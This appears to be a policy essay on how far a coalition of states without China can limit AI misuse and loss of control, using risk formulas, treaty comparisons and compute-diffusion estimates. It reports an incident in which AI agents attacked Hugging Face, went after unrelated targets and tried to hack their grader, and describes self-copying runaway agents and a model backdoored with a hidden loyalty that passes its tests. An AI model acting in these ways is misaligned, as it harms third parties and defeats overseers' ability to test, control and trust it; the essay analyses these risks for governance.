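# How far an AI regime without China can contain misuse and loss of control

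## What a partial AI regime is, and the two kinds of risk it faces

A partial AI regime is a set of binding rules on frontier AI that some leading AI states have joined but at least one, in this case China, has not. American companies build most of the strongest AI systems, Chinese companies follow some way behind, and no treaty on AI safety binds both governments. Several proposals therefore start with the United States and its allies and leave China for later, if at all. The value of such rules depends on which catastrophes they could make less likely without China.

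*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are sometimes called "frontier labs" (Fortune, 2026). Lawmakers need a more precise threshold, and they usually base it on training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a training run). According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's draft rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either have AI revenue above $500 million or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less compute over time, so it would review the threshold every year and eventually replace it with a test of capability.

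The states inside the regime are its *members*, and together they form the *coalition*. If the United States, Britain and Japan made safety testing compulsory and China did not, those three would be the coalition. An *outside developer* is a developer of capable AI that no member can regulate directly, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Members can deny DeepSeek their chips or bar its products from their markets, but they cannot send an inspector into its offices or stop a training run there. DeepSeek's R1 is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and alter them, and no one can recall the copies. American companies also release open-weight models.

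*Misuse* is harm that a person, group or state causes on purpose with an AI system, for example when terrorists use a model to help build a biological weapon. *Loss of control* is harm from an AI system that acts against the intent of those responsible for it, who cannot readily stop it. In a small real example of loss of control in the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm that went after targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed some of its own agents for the group and tried to hack the program that graded it. He acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

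*Cross-border harm* is harm in a country other than the one where the AI system was built or run. An attacker would cause it by using a model on a server in Virginia to shut down a hospital in Lyon, and so would a runaway agent that did the same without being told to.

### A coalition of democracies

The clearest current proposal for a partial regime is Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026. He has a stake in the proposal, since its rules would bind his company and hold back its Chinese rivals. It begins with domestic law. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would have to guard their model weights against theft and report serious incidents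 promptly. Amodei compares this system to the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft.

He would then extend these rules abroad through a coalition of democracies. Members would adopt compatible standards for biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and their police and intelligence services would work together against threats such as terrorists trying to make a weapon with AI. They would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny both to adversaries. They would also defend one another against adversaries' AI and renounce AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and offer access to chips and AI's economic benefits to encourage other countries to meet its standards and join. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually. If that doesn't happen, he thinks the coalition leaves democracies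 best placed to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay out.

This plan imposes no safety rules on outside developers, though it has other ways to reduce the risk they pose. Denying them chips may slow them down, the prospect of membership may tempt their governments to join, and mutual defence may limit the harm if something goes wrong.

By September Amodei had concluded that members must also slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. His plan of that month has three steps:

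1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

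A coalition could carry out the evaluator scheme and the democratic agreement without China. Global coordination would begin to widen the partial regime, and it could be limited or extensive. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece on the essay, lists four ascending levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei wants to protect the American lead. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in the Indian Express reports that he supports limits on chip sales to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The columnist in The New Indian Express sees a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. He draws on a game-theoretic preprint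 from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute about a race between two powers. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. On the columnist's reading, that outcome no longer holds when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but reducing the supply of chips does not have the same effect. A two-player model is weak evidence about Beijing, but it highlights the assumption in Amodei's plan that the time gained through chip controls is worth having even if China's aims do not change.

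*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines American legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

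This goes beyond the June plan, which mainly gave the government power over deployment. The difference matters because a developer can lose control of a system before deploying it. Some critics still find the rules too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told reporters that the rules would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. If he is right, much of the residual risk (what remains when every member complies fully) would come from inside the coalition.

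The sequel changes little on China. Amodei wants cooperation on safety and firm export controls, and he rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He backs three chip bills, which the blogger thezvi identifies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, proposes a coalition under an executive council whose first two members would be the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The coalition would aim to stop progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until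 someone knows how to build it safely, which the team thinks could take decades.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The team estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could not legally repeat that run. To check compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the few factories that make them, and monitor how the chips are used. Because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, the agreement would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary.

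Scher and colleagues insist that a halt include China because one that binds only cautious countries would let the others continue. In 2025 they estimated that an American pause alone might gain around six months. They think cyberattacks, new biological weapons and other harms from AI used as a tool could be unprecedented catastrophes, but that humanity would probably survive them. It might not survive AI systems capable of permanently taking power from it. Those systems are their main reason for wanting a halt, though they expect it to reduce misuse as well. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

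The dispute over China rests on a disagreement about how far care can make AI safe. Amodei holds that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, each developer that a coalition makes more careful reduces the danger, and a partial regime is worth having for that alone. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, including regulators. On that view, a single developer outside the rules is enough to cause disaster, and care by developers who follow the rules does not prevent it either.

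Neither side has proved its premise. thezvi complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their view of alignment in their paper.

Others object to the very idea of a club of democracies. The Toda Peace Institute argues that risks as large as those Amodei describes call for governance beyond a single coalition, and it wants a United Nations process on verification and a certifying body with wider legitimacy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the September plan an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance. That reaction is relevant to whether Beijing would want to join at all.

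### What exists now

The arrangements in place in late 2026 fall well short of both plans. On 29 September Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and a board oversight committee, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also establishes no common auditor or single method of testing. No Chinese company signed. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that places one on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act can therefore apply to a Chinese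 developer that sells in Europe, but not to a model that the developer trains and runs only in China. Governments also compare testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Its main link with Washington on AI safety is a new dialogue that includes a hotline for AI incidents.

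### The common claim, and two cases that blur it

According to a common argument, a few states can contain misuse of AI but not loss of control. On this view, misuse stays among the companies and customers that the developer's home government can regulate. That government can make its developers refuse dangerous requests and check who their users are, which makes its citizens safer whatever China does. Loss of control cannot be confined in this way, because an escaped system could copy itself to servers anywhere, and one careless laboratory would endanger everybody.

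The argument confuses where a danger starts with where the harm occurs. A member can regulate laboratories on its own soil against both kinds of danger, but it has no such power over outside developers. A deliberately made pathogen also crosses borders as easily as a runaway program does. And a would-be attacker whom one model refuses can turn to another that lacks safeguards, which is called displacement. The claim may still hold for particular routes to catastrophe, but classifying a risk as "misuse" or "loss of control" is not enough to show that it does.

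Misuse and loss of control can be hard to tell apart. Harm counts as misuse if a person intended it, however autonomous the software that carries it out. Suppose an extortionist tells an AI agent to copy itself from server to server and lock every file it finds, and arranges things so that even he can't call it back. This is misuse because the agent is doing what he wanted, even though nobody can readily stop it. If the agent went on to hit targets he had wanted it to spare, and he could not stop it, that further harm would be loss of control. Measures against misuse, such as a model that refuses the request or a provider that checks its customers, might have stopped him at the outset. But they do little if he can download an open-weight model able to do the job.

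The other hard case is a misaligned system that uses a weapon. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a human hacker's methods, though no human had asked them to. A future system might likewise order the ingredients of a pathogen unasked. This counts as loss of control because the harm serves no person's purpose. Checks on customers would not help, since there is no malicious customer to find. Prevention depends on how the developer trains, monitors and confines the system.

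However, the target of an attack needs much the same defences in both cases. A hospital has to close the same hole in its network whether the intruder is a criminal or a runaway AI agent, and a company that makes DNA to order has to catch the same dangerous sequence whoever orders it. Members can require these defences on their own territory without China's consent.

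## How risk gets past a regime that some states have not joined

A partial regime can leave its members exposed even if every member obeys it. Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan require all developers in their territory to test their models, guard the weights and refuse dangerous requests, and every developer complies. AI could still harm people in those countries in three ways.

The most obvious way risk gets past the regime is that harm crosses a border. For example, a gang outside the coalition could use a model from a developer also outside it to break into the computers of a hospital in Osaka. The members' rules on models could not prevent this, because the gang would never have used a member's model.

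A blocked user may also switch to a model from outside the regime, which is called displacement. For example, a man in Ohio might ask an American model how to grow a pathogen, be refused, and then download an open-weight model from abroad that answers him. Only the model comes from outside the regime, and the attacker and his victims may live in the same town.

An outside laboratory that no member can inspect could also lose control of a model, which could then copy itself to servers in several countries and do damage there.

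These routes overlap, since the runaway model has to cross a border before it can hurt anyone in Ohio, but they call for different responses. The hospital needs better defences. Stricter refusals will not stop the man in Ohio, because he has already turned to an outside model. Making that model worse at the job or keeping him from buying the laboratory supplies would help more. The failing laboratory has to become more careful, which members can encourage but cannot order.

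### Reasons for making rules international

Cooperation between states is slow and costly, and some problems do not need it. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) uses four factors to decide which problems need it.

A cross-border externality is a harm that an activity in one country imposes on people in another. A government deciding how strictly to regulate a laboratory will mostly count the risk to its own citizens, so it will tend to regulate less than people in other countries would want. All three routes above involve such an externality, because a government outside the regime bears only part of the harm caused by its developers' carelessness.

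The next factor is regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move to escape strict rules. In displacement, the developer stays where it is and its users switch to a laxer one. The third factor is uneven governance capacity, since some states lack the people or expertise to enforce the rules they pass. This can weaken a coalition from within, because a member gains little by promising to audit a laboratory if it cannot carry out the audit. The last factor is interoperability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that incompatible national standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective. China's absence matters least for this factor, because members can agree on a common test among themselves.

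Dennis and colleagues apply the four factors to nine areas of policy. They find that international rules have strong benefits for the oversight of companies that supply computing power, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and the labelling of where content comes from. They find lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, the provenance of training data, chip distribution and the reduction of bias. A coalition could start on most of the first group without China, but in some areas it would get less than the full benefit. For example, if cloud companies in member states check who is renting their chips, a customer who wants to avoid the check can try to rent from a company outside the coalition.

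A smaller regime has advantages too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the drawbacks of coordination: some loss of national sovereignty, less freedom to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations between governments that want different things. Each of these will probably be less of a problem for ten governments with similar aims than for 190. Whether that justifies a smaller regime depends on how much risk comes from the governments left out.

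### Adding up the risk of losing control

Let *a* be the chance that, over some period, a system built inside the coalition escapes control and causes a catastrophe. Let *b* be the same chance for systems built outside. The world gets through the period safely only if neither happens. If the two are independent, the chance of that is (1 − a)(1 − b), and so

total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose members' laboratories carry a 10% risk and outsiders' laboratories carry a 4% risk. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.96, or 13.6%. If the regime cuts the members' risk to 2%, the total falls to 5.9%, less than half of what it was, even though the outsiders have changed nothing.

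If full compliance can reduce the members' own risk only to 2%, the residual risk is the whole 5.9%. Even if compliance removed the members' risk entirely, the outsiders' 4% would remain, and tightening the members' rules further could not reduce it.

A regime reduces total risk less if most of the danger is outside it. If the shares are swapped, so that members carry a 4% risk and outsiders 10%, the total is again 13.6%. A regime that also removes four-fifths of the members' risk brings their share down to 0.8%, but the total only falls to 10.7%.

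The value of a partial regime against loss of control depends much more on who runs the dangerous laboratories than on whether outsiders exist at all. If members' risk is a, outsiders' risk is b, and the two are independent, the total risk is a + b − ab. Each percentage point that members take off their own risk therefore takes (1 − b) points off the total. With outsiders at 4%, that is 0.96 of a point, so members keep nearly all the benefit of their own care.

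This is why a partial regime can be useful even though one careless laboratory endangers everybody. It would achieve little, however, if the risk from outside it were very high. Suppose nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues at MIRI believe, and put the risks from members and non-members at 90% each. Even if great effort cut the members' risk to 10%, the total would fall only from 99% to 91%. Someone who holds that view and someone who holds Amodei's can both accept the formula and still disagree about whether a coalition is worthwhile, because they would put different numbers into the formula.

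The formula also treats two catastrophes as no worse than one. That is reasonable if the catastrophe is the end of humanity. For incidents on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, which could happen repeatedly, it makes more sense to use the expected number of incidents, which is the sum of the members' and outsiders' contributions.

### What displacement does to misuse

The risk from misuse has to be calculated differently because attackers react to being refused. Suppose 100 people would each have used a member state's model in an attack, and safeguards block 90 of them. If all 90 give up, 10% of the attacks remain.

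But suppose 72 of the 90 switch to an outside model, and that this model is good enough for 70% of the attacks they had in mind. About 50 attacks go ahead after all. Together with the 10 that the safeguards missed, that makes 60. In general,

share of attacks left = (1 − k) + k·s·e,

where *k* is the share that safeguards block, *s* is the share of blocked users who switch, and *e* is how well the outside model serves them compared with the one that refused. In the example k = 0.9, s = 0.8 and e = 0.7. These numbers too are only illustrations.

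Better safeguards would do little for the coalition in this example. If its models blocked every dangerous request, 56% of the attacks would still take place, compared with 60% before. Each extra percentage point of blocking prevents only (1 − s·e) points of attacks, here 0.44, and would prevent none if every blocked user switched to an outside model that was just as good. The coalition would gain more by reducing *s* and *e*. Halving *e* to 0.35 would leave about 35% of attacks.

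If an American model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker may well try a Chinese model instead. Misuse outside the regime can therefore undo work that members have already done. Loss of control outside the regime adds to whatever risk members have left, but it does not undo their work, because preventing an accident at an American laboratory does not cause one in China.

If only a few states make their own models safer, they keep most of the benefit against loss of control but may lose most of it against misuse, which is the opposite of the common claim on this narrow point. This calculation covers only safeguards on models. It leaves out defences such as network security and DNA screening, which do not depend on which model an attacker chooses.

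The values of *s* and *e* will differ a great deal between kinds of attack. Some people who meet a refusal will give up because they acted on impulse or do not know how to run a model themselves, but they are probably not the ones to worry about most. A well-organised group is more likely to switch and more likely to succeed afterwards, so a count of attacks could make the safeguards look better than they are. The formula also leaves out people who only ever use outside models. Their attacks have to be added to the total, as the outsiders' risk is in the sum for loss of control.

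Loss-of-control risk can leak in a similar way if strict rules drive laboratories abroad. Suppose the coalition cuts its risk from 10% to 2%, but partly because some developers have left, and their move raises the outsiders' risk from 4% to 6%. The total risk is then 7.9% instead of 5.9%. This would be ordinary regulatory arbitrage, and it seems easier to prevent than displacement, because moving a frontier laboratory means moving its staff and finding it chips, while switching models may take an afternoon.

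### Weakest links and other public goods

A public good, such as clean air, is something that people can enjoy without using it up and that no one can be shut out of for not paying. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) applies this idea to AI. A company or state that pays for safety bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to free-ride on the others, and the world ends up with too little safety. The paper also describes an exception, the "privileged group", in which one actor has so much at stake that it will supply the good alone and let others benefit. For example, the United States might hold its laboratories to a high standard for its own sake, which would also make people in Brazil safer.

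The harm from free-riding depends on how individual efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared several possibilities in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a city wall. In the *total-effort* case, the city's safety depends on the sum of everyone's work on the wall. In the *weakest-link* case, it depends on the height of the wall at its lowest point. In the *best-shot* case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

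The political economist Scott Barrett applied similar types to relations between states in his book *Why Cooperate?* and added others. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his table. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, which Barrett calls a "single best effort", because one capable country can do it for everybody. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country that still has the disease can reinfect the rest. Mutual restraint goods are those that countries supply by not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Restraint costs no money, but Barrett classifies it as hard to enforce.

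AI safety involves both best-shot goods and mutual restraint. AI Impacts treats the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence as a best-shot good, because if one country finds the answer, it exists for all. Refraining from a race, or from using a superintelligence to seize an advantage, is mutual restraint. MIRI's proposed halt would also be mutual restraint, which is one reason MIRI wants China in it from the start. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

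Under the formula above, the chance of getting through safely is the product of everyone's safety, so members' extra care still counts when outsiders are careless. In a true weakest-link problem, safety would depend only on the least careful party. Varian shows that when each party in such a problem can see what the others do, none has any reason to make more effort than the one who cares least. A coalition that mistook loss of control for a weakest-link problem might reasonably decide to relax its rules to the level of the laxest outsider.

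Safeguards against misuse can come much closer to being only as strong as the weakest one. If every blocked user switched to an equally capable model outside the regime, an attacker's chances of success would depend only on the most helpful model he could find.

Varian also considers an adversary who is trying to make the system fail. In his model, the attacker gives up when the defender's cost per unit of effort is low relative to what it would lose and the attacker's is high relative to what it would win. In the reverse case, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps trying. A capable AI model from outside the regime lowers the cost of attacking, so it may bring back attackers who had given up, and the hospital then bears the cost of keeping them out.

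Barrett's favourite comparison, between the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols, suggests that a partial agreement can be designed to draw in the states outside it. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, recounts that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out, once enough others had joined. Staying out became expensive, and most states signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only the 38 wealthiest countries and gave more than 150 others a reason to free-ride. Amodei's coalition is closer to Montreal, because it offers chips to those who meet its standards.

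Anomaly doubts that the design of the treaties explains the whole difference. Replacing the chemicals that damage ozone was cheap, unlike replacing fossil fuels. The same doubt applies to AI. If safety requires a few weeks of testing, trade pressure might be enough to make an outsider accept it. That pressure is much less likely to work if safety means giving up a technology that the outsider's government thinks will determine who runs the world.

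### When failures are not independent

The formula for loss of control assumes that what happens in one laboratory is independent of what happens in another. This is doubtful, because laboratories use similar architectures and training methods, and researchers carry ideas between them. A method with a hidden flaw may therefore fail in several laboratories.

In the extreme case, failures are nested, meaning that the more dangerous side fails whenever the safer side does. The total risk then equals the larger of the two risks, and AI safety does become a weakest-link good. The table compares this case with independent failures, using the same illustrative numbers.

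| Members' risk | Outsiders' risk | Total if independent | Total if nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 13.6% | 10% |
| 2% | 4% | 5.9% | 4% |
| 4% | 10% | 13.6% | 10% |
| 0.8% | 10% | 10.7% | 10% |

Correlation lowers the total in every row because some of the disasters coincide, leaving fewer separate ways for things to go wrong. It can also make the members' efforts futile. In the last two rows members cut their risk by four-fifths, but under nested failures the total does not change, because every disaster they prevent at home would have coincided with one abroad that they cannot prevent. The true total is presumably somewhere between the two columns, but nobody has the data to say where.

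Members can also help by publishing any better method they find for keeping a model under control, since outsiders may adopt it. In the earlier, less favourable case, members' risk is down to 0.8% and outsiders' risk is 10%. If the published method halves the outsiders' risk, the total drops from 10.7% to 5.8%. That is a bigger reduction than members achieved by using the method themselves.

Safety work is the best-shot part of the problem, and probably the cheapest way for a coalition to reduce a risk that it cannot regulate. But some safety work also makes models more capable, and some of it needs capable models to begin with, which Blomquist and colleagues call safety-capability entanglement. Sharing such work may therefore help outsiders build the systems the coalition fears, while keeping it secret leaves them to build those systems without the safety benefits.

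The members' risk may also depend on the outsiders, which the formula does not show. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish accidents and misuse from *structural* risks, which arise when a technology changes the incentives around it. They argue that national standards work better for governing the use of AI than its development, where developers and states compete and each is tempted to cut corners. A member that fears a Chinese lead may weaken its own rules. In the formula, *a* would then rise even though nothing had happened in any outside laboratory. A coalition agreement helps to the extent that American, British and Japanese laboratories are racing one another, but it helps less if their main rival is outside the coalition.

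### More than one outsider

The discussion so far has treated outsiders as a single block with a single risk. In practice there could be several, and small risks accumulate. If five outside developers each carry an independent 2% risk, their combined risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With twenty developers, it is about 33%. A coalition could judge each of the twenty reasonably safe and wrongly conclude that the group is safe too.

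This can happen even if no developer is reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want only the common good and can each take a step that affects everybody. Each member judges the step separately, with some error. If the step is harmful, it still goes ahead as soon as one member overestimates its value by enough, which becomes more likely as the number of members grows. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

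*The Unilateralist's Curse* gives the mathematics in an earlier version (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). If *p* is the chance that any one agent mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In the paper's example, the true value of the step is −1, and each agent sees that value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent mistakes the step for a good one about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and about 58% with five.

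Open-weight releases fit this description well. Suppose ten developers each have a model that would be dangerous to release. Nine keep theirs private, but the tenth believes that the benefits to science outweigh the danger and publishes the weights. The other nine developers' caution has only delayed the danger.

Some remedies need no enforcement. An agent who knows about the unilateralist's curse can consider what it would mean if everyone else had decided against a step, and require stronger evidence before taking it. In a simple case calculated by Bostrom and colleagues, where the true value of a step typically varies by about 1 around zero, two agents should each act only if the value appears to be above 0.54, and four agents only if it appears to be above 1. Agents can also leave the decision to the group or to an institution, which Bostrom and colleagues recommend as a general principle.

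A partial regime can apply that principle to its own members. Suppose ten developers each have the 16% error rate from the example, and five of them are in the coalition. If all ten decide alone, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step is 82%. If the coalition's five members decide jointly, and their joint judgment is no better than a single company's, there are six separate decisions and the chance falls to 65%, which is still high. A joint decision should be better than a single company's because more people have looked at the evidence, but even if it were always right, there would still be a 58% chance that at least one of the five outsiders takes the harmful step.

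All this assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Developers who read the same research and run the same tests will often make the same mistakes, and then adding another developer adds less risk. But the agents in the model want only what is good for everyone, while a real company may also want customers, and that self-interest increases the risk.

### How long a head start lasts

The values in the sums above change as a capability spreads, and a regime can do things in the first year that it can no longer do in the third.

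Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread of AI capabilities by the falling cost of training. The price of hardware determines how many computing operations a given investment buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines the level of performance those operations produce. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

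Falling costs have two effects. Pilz and colleagues take this idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020), which developed it for training data. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead again. A dangerous capability will therefore usually appear first at one of the richest developers, then spread to medium-sized companies, and finally come within reach of individuals, by which time the leaders will have moved on to newer capabilities.

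Figures from Pilz and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how long developers with smaller budgets would take to catch up with the leader's present level. Better algorithms halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years. Together these would halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. A developer with a third of the leader's budget would then reach that level in about ten months, and one with a tenth of the budget in about 22. This is consistent with one case they cite, in which the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for a tenth of the price.

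On these assumptions, chip controls that cut an outside developer's budget from a third of the leader's to a tenth would add about a year to the coalition's head start. The estimate is crude, because image recognition may be a poor guide to today's general-purpose models and the calculation assumes that everyone gets new algorithms at once. Leading companies now keep their best methods secret, which would lengthen the head start.

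Outsiders can gain a dangerous capability without delay if a company publishes a model's weights or a spy steals them, since they then have the model without paying to train it. Some dangerous models may also be small. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3. A rule that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP would miss a specialised model of that size.

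Anyone who quotes a figure for how far others are "behind" should specify which delay it measures. The delay before a Chinese company matches the best American model shows roughly when a laboratory outside the regime could lose control of a system that powerful, so it bears on *b*. The delay before anyone can download such a model, whoever made it, bears on *e*, because a blocked user will turn to that model. The two delays may differ, since American companies publish weights too. A delay counted from the day the leading model goes on sale also leaves out the months the model spent inside its developer's laboratory. Models that score the same on a general test may differ on a dangerous task, so the delay in cyberattack ability has to be measured separately.

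Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused, others would reach the level at which it stopped in six months. The estimate does not cover whether they would ever overtake an America that kept going, but that hardly matters for a particular danger. Once a model from outside the regime can help someone make a weapon, a much more capable American model does little to reduce that danger unless it can be used for defence.

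Pilz and colleagues think a stronger model can sometimes protect against misuse of a weaker one. For example, it could find the flaws in a hospital's software before attackers with a weaker model do. The researchers are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

Members' safeguards prevent fewer attacks as outside models improve. In the earlier example of 100 attackers, members' models block 90, of whom 72 switch to an outside model. Soon after the coalition reaches a new capability, the best outside model might serve only a tenth of those 72. About 17 attacks would then go ahead, including the 10 that members' models never blocked. Once the outside model can serve 70% of those who switch, the total rises to about 60, even though no member has relaxed its rules.

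## Misuse whose harm stays inside one country

Displacement does the most damage when an attacker needs little besides a capable model. A government that wants to monitor its own citizens also needs their messages and location records, police who will act on the results, and laws or officials that allow it. Someone who wants to overthrow a government also needs soldiers, or machines that can replace them. Each member controls nearly all of these things on its own territory, so if a few states can contain any kind of misuse, they should be able to contain this kind.

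In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries more about established powers using AI to seize or entrench control than about terrorists using it to cause destruction. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the possible culprits, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that naming AI companies is awkward for him.

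### Surveillance and repression by a government

A shortage of labour used to limit mass surveillance. *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes a hypothetical linguist at the National Security Agency who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. Such people are rare, so the agency has to choose whom they listen to. Even without a language barrier, a government that recorded two hours of speech a day from each of a million people would need 250,000 listeners working eight-hour shifts to hear it all. Software that transcribes, translates and sorts speech could replace almost all of them.

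A model could then link the recordings to other data about the speakers and infer what each of them thinks. Amodei fears that a government could draw up a list of everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so openly. Arresting the people on the list or barring them from jobs would also take human cooperation, and some police officers refuse cruel orders. AI could take over part of this work too, from choosing penalties to flying armed drones.

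Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. The company expects frontier models to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive. But the system in Xinjiang already works without them, so a government does not need the best AI to repress people on a large scale.

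This makes rules on developers a weak barrier. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company had no technical way to enforce those terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. If a developer refuses to sell, the government can buy from a competitor or run an open-weight model on its own computers. In the displacement formula, *s* and *e* would both be close to 1.

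A rule on the state works better because it applies whichever model an agency uses, and a country can pass and enforce it without China's consent. A legislature can forbid agencies to collect or buy certain data and require a warrant before they search the rest. A court can enforce those limits whether an agency runs a DeepSeek model or Anthropic's Claude.

People in China gain very little from such laws. Members can deny the Chinese government chips, and Amodei thinks a coalition with a commanding lead could limit the abuses of autocracies. A chip shortage might reduce the number of conversations the state can process. But Anthropic hopes at best for a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities, and such a lead does little to help people whom older systems already monitor.

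### A seizure of power by a small group

In an ordinary coup, the plotters need soldiers to obey them, officials to keep the state running and many other people to stand aside. Any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation.

A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. To do so, he would need to control what the state buys and what instructions its systems follow. The law can stop him by requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders and by dividing control of it among several people.

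Someone at an AI developer could instead build a secret loyalty into a model. Suppose an executive has the model trained to obey him in a crisis and to behave normally until then. The model passes its tests, and the army installs it in drones. The model also helps train its successor and passes the loyalty on. The executive needs access to the training process but very few accomplices, especially if AI does most of the research. Davidson and his coauthors want outside audits for secret loyalties and strong internal security, so that no one can tamper with a model unnoticed. An army can also buy from several developers, so that one corrupted model does not control all its weapons.

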